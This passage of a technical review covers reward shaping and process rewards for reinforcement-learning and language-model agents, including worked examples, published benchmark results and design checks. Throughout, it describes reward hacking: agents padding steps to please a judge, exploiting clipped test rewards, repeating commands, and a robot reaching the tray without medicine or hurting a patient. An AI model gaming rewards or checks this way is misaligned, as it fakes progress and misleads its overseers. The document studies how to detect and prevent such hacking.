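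Most of the overall gain over outcome-only training came from the fine cut, the longest of the four tasks. On the other three, outcome-only training did about as well. Fine cuts also had the most uneven runs. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 55% and 9% for choosing shots. Outcome rewards can't separate good turns from bad ones within a run, so a step reward should help most on uneven runs.

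Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so the gap between 0.447 and 0.413 could be partly luck. The jump in unfinished runs from 0.3% to 44.1% is much less likely to be luck. They also chose when to cut λ after seeing the curves from the fixed version. A designer can copy that method only if they have a reliable outcome score to monitor during training.

### Adding up scores, or taking the lowest

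Zhao and colleagues compared turns with one another rather than adding up their ratings. More often, researchers treat a process reward model's scores like any other reward, so the value of a step is the sum of the scores from that step to the end. This gives the agent a direct reason to pad its work, because each extra step with a positive score increases the sum.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
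|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sum from here on | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest from here on | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A correct solution with four scores of 0.9 has a sum of 3.6, which is higher than the wrong solution's 2.9. But if the model adds ten harmless restatements to the wrong solution, each scoring 0.6, its sum rises to 8.9. The designer could subtract a fixed amount from every score, like the step penalty that cancelled the loop in the corridor. But the right amount depends on how the judge scores padding, and the model can look for padding that scores higher.

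Cheng and colleagues proposed a different fix in *Stop Summation* (2025), which defines the value of a step as the lowest score from that step onwards. The ten restatements then can't raise the value of any step. They leave the first three steps at 0.2 and reduce the fourth from 0.9 to 0.6. This definition also assigns blame more sensibly, because the steps up to and including the mistake get a low value and the sound step after it does not.

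In experiments on mathematical reasoning, training on the sum of the rewards collapsed almost from the start. Training on the minimum reward matched the results of rewarding correct final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. The best model was trained on the minimum together with some rewards for correct answers.

Scoring a solution by its lowest-rated step has its own weaknesses. It doesn't distinguish one mistake from five, and a single unfair rating can give a good solution a low score. A model can also reduce the risk of a low score by taking fewer steps. The method suits mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, better than software, where a programmer may temporarily break something while fixing something else. And if the judge overrates every step, the lowest rating will also be too high.

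### Four designs compared

Software and web tasks offer firmer evidence of progress than a judge's opinion of each step. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses test results, while Tev, a system by Hu and colleagues, uses a hidden answer key. Lean4AgenticRL combines a judge with penalties that a program can check. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes MiRA, a training method that uses subgoals on websites.

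| Design | What counts as progress | What checks it | Policy invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-MILE | Tests passing, relevant files seen | Test runs and tool logs | Lost through several changes to the formula |
| Tev | Completed parts of the final product | A program with the answer key | Given up on purpose |
| Lean4AgenticRL | Goals met at each stage of work | Programs and a judge | Never applied |
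| MiRA | Subgoals completed | A judge | Given up to make learning easier |

### Paying for tests that start to pass

A bug-fixing task usually comes with a few tests that fail now and should pass after the fix, and many more that pass now and should go on passing. Cui and colleagues combine both groups in a potential:

Φ = 0.05 × n + 0.2 × (p − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b)

Here p is the share of the failing tests that the agent has fixed, b is the share of the passing tests that it has broken, and [b > 0] is 1 if it has broken any. The term n measures how many of the relevant files the agent has seen. A file counts as 0.2 once its path appears in a search result and as 1 once the agent has seen its contents, and the agent never loses this credit. If the agent has seen every relevant file, fixed half of the failing tests and broken 5% of the passing tests, the potential is 0.05 + 0.2 × (0.5 −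 0.1 − 0.025), or 0.125.

The reward for a turn is the change in Φ. Cui and colleagues repeat the agent's edits in a second copy of the program and run the tests there, so they get test results after every edit without making the agent wait. This adds about two seconds to an average run.

They claim that rewarding differences in potential naturally prevents reward hacking. Reading a file again adds no reward, and an agent that deliberately breaks a test loses as much reward as it later gains by repairing it. They argue this from the formula and report no experiment testing it.

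For bug fixing, the argument still holds against those two tricks. The method also adds *backward credit*, which gives each turn a fifth of the later changes in potential, multiplied by 0.9 for each turn of delay. If an agent loses x by breaking something and regains it on the next turn, the first turn gets −x + 0.2 × 0.9x, or −0.82x, so training still discourages the breakage. However, the method doesn't preserve policy invariance, because a failed run keeps the potential it ends with and the backward credit doesn't cancel as the terms in the original formula do.

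The claim is weaker for tasks in which the agent writes a whole program from scratch. The reward for each turn is 0.1 times the change in the number of passing tests, but Cui and colleagues *clip* that change to at most 3 tests gained or 6 lost. Suppose one edit breaks 30 tests and the agent then repairs them three per turn. It loses 0.6 once and gains 0.3 ten times, for a net reward of 2.4, even though the program has only returned to its original state. Rewarding differences in potential is supposed to prevent this kind of loop.

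An agent may not easily learn this loop in training. With backward credit, the turn that breaks the 30 tests gets about −0.25, and even an endless series of repairs would raise that only to −0.06. But the turns leading up to the damage and all the repairs do gain. Cui and colleagues also test consecutive edits to the same files as one edit, so a loop confined to those files would cancel out.

Agents can also exploit the clipping less destructively by splitting their work into small edits. One edit that makes 30 tests pass earns 0.3, while ten edits that each make three more tests pass earn 3 in total.

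The results show no sign of padding. On one benchmark for writing whole programs, the trained agent scored 33.1 and took 90 turns on average, against 28.0 and 124 turns with outcome-only GRPO. For bug fixing, the ablations separate the parts of the reward:

| Training reward | Bugs fixed, SWE-bench Verified | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 53.6% | 80 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 58.2% | 114 |
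| Ratings from a judge with a task-specific checklist | 60.5% | 117 |
| SWE-MILE without the test term | 60.7% | 96 |
| SWE-MILE without backward credit | 61.4% | 94 |
| SWE-MILE without the file term | 62.0% | 87 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 82 |

These are the best checkpoints from each training run. Some of the restraint may come from another rule, which reduces the outcome reward if an agent fixes the bug but keeps working until it hits a limit. The reward becomes the fraction of the run completed when the tests first passed, so an agent that succeeds on turn 50 and is still working on turn 200 gets 0.25 instead of 1. Performance dropped when Cui and colleagues gave the potentials too much weight, and the drop was sharpest for the test term.

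### Letting partial progress count

Hu and colleagues build each training task backwards from its solution. In one task, the agent has to turn six months of messy sales records into a clean database. A program first generates the correct database, then produces the input files from it and damages them in known ways. Because the program has the right answer for every part of the work, it can grade an unfinished database after each turn.

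The potential Φ is a weighted average of these grades, from 0 to 1, and no part can score higher than the parts it depends on. A correct summary built on a wrong table of sales earns nothing. The reward for a run is

R = 1 if the run passes + 0.25 × Φ at the end

Under the invariance theorem, the potential should be zero at the end of an episode, but Hu and colleagues deliberately don't set it to zero. If they did, the extra rewards would add up to the same total in every run. That cancellation makes potential-based shaping safe, but it also means the extra rewards can't help a method that learns by comparing the totals of whole runs. A group of failed runs would tie again, and the model would learn nothing from it.

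To show the difference, they ran an untrained and a trained model on 12 versions of the database task, eight times each. All 192 runs failed, so outcome rewards would have given no signal in any of the 24 groups of eight runs, while Φ varied within every group. One run completed the database but never submitted it, so it earned 0.25 instead of 1.25.

Every passing run earns 1.25 and every failing run at most 0.25, so no single failure can outscore a success. That does not settle which *policy* scores higher, since a policy is a mixture of successes and failures. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures are 90% complete, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures are 10% complete. The average rewards are

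- 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33
- 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.27

Training would favour the policy that succeeds half as often. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that it can happen only when the two policies' success rates are less than 20 percentage points apart. On tasks where models succeed a few per cent of the time, nearly every comparison falls within that range. The design assumes that a policy whose failed attempts nearly complete the task may still be the better one to continue training from.

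Agents could also exploit the potential itself, so each task is checked before it is used. Fourteen attempts to cheat must all score 0, and the score must fall when the agent destroys finished work.

The evidence that the reward helps is thin. Hu and colleagues compared rewards on a 9-billion-parameter model, using 18 test tasks with five attempts at each. The average score was 0.25 without training, 0.25 with outcome rewards, and 0.29 with the change in potential as the reward. The number of tasks solved at least once rose from one (6%) to two (11%). The new reward also cut the computing time per training step by almost half because fewer groups were wasted.

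They also tried rewarding the agent at every turn with the potential itself, which is a closeness reward. The average score was the same, 0.29, but in more runs the agent filled its context before submitting anything, much like the robot that waited beside the goal.

A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, improved from 9% to 14% on one set of harder tasks and from 4% to 10% on another. Both comparisons are with the untrained model, so they do not separate the effect of the reward from that of the new training tasks.

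### Penalties for going through the motions

In Lean4AgenticRL, the agent first writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and checking the fix. A separate language model translates the plan into formal conditions in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Programs check the conditions that they can, and a judge decides the rest. Every turn in a stage then gets a reward that depends on whether the stage met its goal and whether the run succeeded:

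| | Stage met its goal | Stage did not |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Run failed | −0.8 | −1.2 |

These rewards apply only if all the runs in a group fail or at least 75% succeed, because the outcome alone gives little to learn from in such groups. In other groups, the agent gets only the outcome reward, 1 or −1.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues foresaw that an agent might put on a show for the judge. If a stage calls for repeated attempts at a fix, for example, the agent could run the same test several times and change nothing. They therefore wrote six rules that a program can check. A turn breaks a rule if the agent

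- runs the same command for the third time in a row
- reruns a command within a stage without having changed anything
- runs a command that does nothing, or only waits
- prints fixed text to the screen
- runs a script that only prints fixed text
- takes no action at all before the final turn

A turn that breaks a rule gets a reward of −1, or keeps its existing reward if that is lower. The rules never add reward, so the agent can't earn anything by following them elaborately. The penalty can lower a turn's reward from 1.5 to −1 in a successful run, but by at most 0.2 in a failed one.

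The rules were tested by training Qwen3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without them. The model solved 44.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified before training, 49.4% after training without the rules, and 56.0% after training with them. The model trained without the rules repeated commands 67% more often than the untrained model. It also learned to print pointless messages and reread files, which filled up its context. Such behaviour almost disappeared with the rules.

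The training formula averages over the turns in each stage, so a longer stage doesn't count for more. The agent seems to have padded its work because the judge gave padded work higher scores, and taking the minimum of the scores would not have stopped it. The low number of rule violations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because violations were counted using the same rules. An agent could make a trivial edit between two identical tests without breaking any rule. The rise in solved problems is better evidence, because the judge doesn't affect that score.

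### Subgoals on the web

Wang, Gooding and colleagues first studied how web agents fail. On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of website tasks, agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in nearly half of their attempts. Many went round in unproductive loops. The researchers therefore split each task into subgoals. The agent uses these to plan, and the training method, MiRA, uses them to give extra rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the agent has completed a subgoal, and a separate trained model judges the final result.

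MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, a small open model, from 6.4% to 43.0%. The best earlier open model had reached 38.4%. The rise reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the subgoal rewards contributed.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues accept that their rewards do not preserve the best policy. They reason that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in complex environments, where nobody knows the true potential, and that practical methods give up the guarantee to make learning easier. But the invariance theorem holds for any potential, however inaccurate. They also list changing potentials among the methods that relax the guarantee, although Devlin and Kudenko proved that it still holds when the potential changes during training.

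The paper also says that using milestones strictly as auxiliary rewards guarantees that the agent is not biased against the real goal. But an auxiliary reward can still cause harm. The bonus in cell 5 was auxiliary, and the robot shuttled back and forth to collect it.

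## Designing and testing a waypoint reward

A designer can find many of these failures before training by calculating the reward for the intended behaviour and comparing it with what an agent could earn by cheating.

### A delivery robot on paper

Suppose a hospital robot has to fetch medicine from the pharmacy and put it in a tray on a ward. An episode ends when the robot reaches the tray, when it triggers its own emergency stop, or after 100 steps. The designer picks the pharmacy counter, the main lobby and the ward door as waypoints. The counter is 5 steps from the start. From there, the robot can reach the ward door by a back corridor (20 steps) or through the lobby (28 steps), and the tray is 5 steps past the door. The quickest delivery therefore takes 30 steps and skips the lobby.

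Before writing a reward, the designer writes down the true test of success, which is whether the right medicine is in the right tray within 100 steps. Partial progress doesn't count. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows why by comparing two taxi services. One always stops exactly halfway through the trip, while the other completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 50% progress, but most passengers would rather have a trip cancelled than be left stranded.

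Next, the designer drafts a reward and adds up what five different runs would earn:

- **Draft 1** gives 10 points for every arrival at a waypoint and 15 for reaching the tray.
- **Draft 2** pays for each waypoint only once and subtracts 1 point per step.
- **Draft 3** cuts the waypoint bonus to 5.
- **Draft 4** raises the tray reward to 100.
- **Draft 5** adds 3 points for every step on the ward, to help with the last stretch.

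| Draft | Direct delivery | Loop at the pharmacy | Wait at the ward door | Detour through the lobby | Stop on step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | **480** | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −90 | −80 | **7** | −1 |
| 3 | −5 | −95 | −90 | −8 | **−1** |
| 4 | **80** | −95 | −90 | 77 | −1 |
| 5 | 98 | −95 | **138** | 95 | −1 |

Under draft 1, the robot earns the most reward by stepping on and off the pharmacy counter. Draft 2 stops that, but the lobby bonus more than offsets the 8 extra steps needed to collect it. Draft 3 removes the incentive for the detour, but a delivery now earns a negative total reward, so the robot does best by stopping at once. Draft 4 is the first under which the intended run earns the most reward. This is no longer true under draft 5, which rewards the robot for standing on the ward.

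If the robot needs more guidance than draft 4 gives, potential-based shaping is safer than draft 5. If the potential is minus the number of steps remaining, and zero whenever a run ends, shaping adds 30 points to all five runs and doesn't change their order. These totals don't include discounting, so the designer should recalculate them with the γ used in training. With γ = 0.99, direct delivery still scores higher than the detour under draft 4, 57 to 50.

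The calculation catches the loops, waits, detours and early endings that the designer thinks of. It can't show whether the robot will find the tray. A robot that gets stuck needs an easier starting point or better exploration, using a method such as Sibling Rivalry.

### A run that nobody listed

Suppose the designer now trains the robot on draft 4, pausing regularly to run 100 deliveries and count how many pass the success test. The return climbs to 83, but the success rate stays at 0. The robot has learned to go straight to the ward without the medicine. That takes 22 steps and earns 5 + 100 − 22 = 83 points. The reward code only checks that the robot has reached the tray, while the success test checks that the tray contains medicine.

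The return alone should have made the designer suspicious. They had calculated that a direct delivery earns 80, so a robot earning more than that must be doing something else.

Knox and colleagues suggest confirming such a loophole by taking a bad episode, changing it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and comparing the two returns. Here, adding the trip to the pharmacy lowers the return from 83 to 80, so the reward is at fault.

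Tracking success separately can expose exploits that nobody predicted, but only after the robot has learned them. The count is also noisy. If the robot's real success rate is 80%, a sample of 100 deliveries will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. A designer who uses these counts to decide when to stop training, or to choose among many rewards, will tend to pick a lucky result, so the final test needs new deliveries. Some of these should use a different layout, because a robot that has learned to go to the end of the corridor rather than to the tray will pass every test in the original building.

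### Paying only for the right order

The designer could fix draft 4 by adding a check for medicine to the tray reward. A more general remedy is to make each payment depend on what the robot has already done. An *automaton* does this with a short list of stages and rules for moving between them:

| Stage | Event that moves the robot on | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Loads the medicine | 5 |
| Loaded | Reaches the ward door | 5 |
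| On the ward | Puts the medicine in the tray | 100 |

The robot gets no reward for reaching the ward door without medicine, so a run without it earns only step penalties. The lobby is no longer a waypoint, because a delivery doesn't require it. As in the grid with flags, the robot also needs its current stage as an input.

The designer must decide what happens when the robot goes backwards. Suppose it can put the medicine back on the counter, return to the first stage and load again. Each round takes two steps and earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, so the robot gains by repeating it. To prevent this loop, the automaton has to take back the 5 points when the robot unloads.

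Designers can also state the order in *temporal logic*, a notation for conditions over time, and have a program build the automaton. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use the formula

¬a U (a ∧ F b)

A delivery task can be specified as "not a, until a happens and b happens eventually", where a is loading and b is delivering. The simplest automaton for this specification gives a reward of 1 once the robot has done both in order and 0 before that, so the reward is still sparse.

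Their alternative grades each condition from 0 to 1. "And" takes the lower of two grades, and "eventually" takes the highest grade reached. If the delivery grade rises evenly with closeness to the tray, a loaded robot halfway there scores 0.5. In their experiments, graded rewards did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and in some environments they beat rewards written by hand.

But the robot receives this grade at every step, which makes it a positive closeness reward. One step from the tray, the grade is 0.96. If delivery ends the episode, delivering earns 1 more point, while waiting there until step 100 earns about 68. Rewarding changes in the grade, instead of the grade itself, would remove the incentive to wait.

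The notation can also express safety rules. If the agent breaks one, Adalat and Belardinelli fix its reward at zero or a negative number for the rest of the episode. In a task with a step penalty, zero would be a mistake if it also replaced that penalty, because the agent could escape further penalties by breaking the rule.

An automaton catches skipped steps and steps in the wrong order. It still depends on a *labelling function*, the code that decides whether a condition such as "loaded" is true. If that code only checks for weight on the robot's shelf, a box of gloves will make "loaded" true. The automaton also can't add a condition that the designer forgot.

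### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Published rewards often fail much simpler checks than these. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined 10 in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. They proposed eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

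| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank runs as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would have |
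| Can an agent learn a loophole? | No blatant cases; one car hugged the centre of the track |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | 9 of 10 papers |

For the ranking check, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. For the risk check, they asked how often a car could crash before the reward favoured staying parked. Even the most cautious reward would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

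The delivery robot's reward fails the risk check as well. Suppose a crash on step 15 ends the episode without a penalty. A robot that has loaded the medicine by then has earned 5 − 15 = −10. A successful delivery earns 80 and stopping immediately earns −1, so setting off is worthwhile if the chance of success, p, satisfies

80p − 10(1 − p) > −1

Raising the tray reward to 100 stopped the robot from giving up, but it also made the robot reckless. The robot should now set off whenever p, the chance of completing a trip without a crash, is above 0.1, even if almost nine trips in ten end in a crash. To make it stay put whenever more than one trip in 1,000 would end in a crash, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 81,000 points.

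A penalty that large could teach a clumsy robot never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

These checks catch a reward that ranks two known outcomes wrongly, but they don't test whether an agent can learn from that reward. They are also difficult to do in complicated settings. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can manually rule out every way a driving reward might encourage bad behaviour, and calls for automatic checks.

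### Tuning by trial and error

People usually design rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. This approach risks *overfitting* the reward, which means tuning it so closely to one algorithm or group of settings that it works poorly with others.

Booth and colleagues studied this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so drinking is a waypoint. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

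They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. Changing the discount factor γ or the learning rate almost completely reshuffled the ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was never above 0.12. With one reward, agents' total scores were between 5,000 and 20,000 when γ was 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 when γ was 0.8.

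Some of this may not be overfitting. A different discount factor can change which policy is best, so the same four numbers can describe different tasks. A second test avoids part of this problem by using 107 human-written rewards that all specified the right behaviour at least in the easier layouts. Across four learning algorithms, the rank correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The right policy scored highest under 25 of the 30 rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 14 when they were in opposite corners. Overall, 53% of the participants submitted a reward that was wrong in at least one layout.

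One participant's reward gave

- −1 for being hungry and thirsty
- 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty
- −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry
- 1 for being neither

Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so if the food is nine steps away, it has only a 39% chance of getting there before it needs to drink again. It loses a point for every step that it is both hungry and thirsty. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps.

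Most participants (83%) rated each state separately, as if grading how good it was. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Calculating the return of whole runs would catch this mistake.

Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That percentage may be a little high, since someone with several discarded rewards has several chances to meet the criterion by luck. Nearly all participants (97%) also shaped their rewards out of habit, although every algorithm on offer could learn the task without shaping.

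Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a training setting the designer can tune. The delivery robot's separate success test follows the same principle. The test keeps tuning from changing the goal, but it doesn't prevent overfitting, which the designer has to catch by retraining with another algorithm or different settings.

Rewards that work only in easy layouts also support an idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). The paper treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent using this method considers other goals that fit the same evidence and avoids risky behaviour.

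### Asking which run is better

Newer tools help designers compare a reward with people's judgements before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, show an expert pairs of runs and count how often the reward agrees with the expert's choice. Without ties, their score is

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

The score runs from −1 to 1, and potential-based shaping doesn't affect it as long as all the runs have the same distribution of starting states. Suppose the hospital designer compares direct delivery with each of the other four runs. Draft 1 agrees with the designer twice and disagrees twice, so it scores 0. Drafts 2 and 3 score 0.5, and draft 4 scores 1. The score reflects only the runs being compared, so also including the run without medicine would lower draft 4's score to 0.6.

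*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the agreement score helps people tune rewards. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Everyone could see the return of each run, and six people also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the real difference could be much smaller. Tuning was still hard work, and people made an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

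People can compare only the runs they are shown, so it helps to search for revealing ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses a program to search for environments where a proposed reward might lead to bad behaviour. In one example, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. A designer who tested only difficult-looking traffic would have missed the crash.

### Rewards written by language models

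Language models can now do much of this drafting and revising. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward code for agents in MiniGrid, a collection of grid puzzles. In one puzzle, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal.

They found two common faults in the code and one rarer one:

- **Reward flooding.** Small rewards at every step add up to more than the task is worth. One function paid 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
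- **Misread rules.** The code confuses the numbers for different actions, for example, or uses information that the environment doesn't provide.
- **Weak shaping.** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

Their remedy is a loop that compares the return with the success rate:

1. The language model writes a reward function.
2. An agent trains on it for 500 episodes. If it succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop ends.
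3. Otherwise, a program looks for warning signs. An average return above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, the shaping may be too weak.
4. The language model receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and revises the function.

After at most three revisions, a new agent trains on the final function for 3,000 episodes. In one run, the first function gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore brought as much reward as opening the door. The success rate was 29%. The language model removed the reward for holding the key, and after further revisions the final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

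The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

| Puzzle | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| UnlockPickup | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

In the last two puzzles, agents did best with no shaping at all. In the first three, much of the gain came from the instructions, because the revision prompt included a list of common mistakes that the prompt for the first attempt lacked. When Wang, Tang and colleagues gave both versions the same full instructions, the effect of revision ranged from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16 across three language models and two puzzles. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing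 several functions and improving the best one worked about as well.

The warnings could also do harm. In three runs on KeyCorridor, the success rate rose from 71% to 100% with the reward-hacking warning turned off, which suggests that the warning had been triggering unnecessary changes. In two running and hopping tasks with no definition of success, the program recorded a success rate of zero every time, so it kept warning of reward hacking and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. The loop can catch flooding and other exploits that raise return without raising success, but it needs a reliable success test.

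### When the success test is incomplete

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six automated methods and tests 30 individual design choices, only four of which clearly helped. One was to judge each candidate reward by the agent's success at the task. Another was to keep the version of the agent that had earned the most under its own reward. This is risky if the reward has a loophole, because the version that best exploits the loophole may earn the most.

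Two of the benchmark's creators also watched the trained agents. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots, 9 earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward for tasks such as walking and crawling. The two raters judged all 9 unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

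Here the score that was supposed to measure success was itself a proxy, so tracking it separately from the training reward would not have revealed the problem. Watching the robots exposed the strange gaits, but a viewer can't see how hard a robot is pressing, so a designer also has to record forces and speeds. The hospital robot's test would pass a delivery in which the robot knocked over a patient on the way to the tray, so a designer who reviews only the failed deliveries would never see it.
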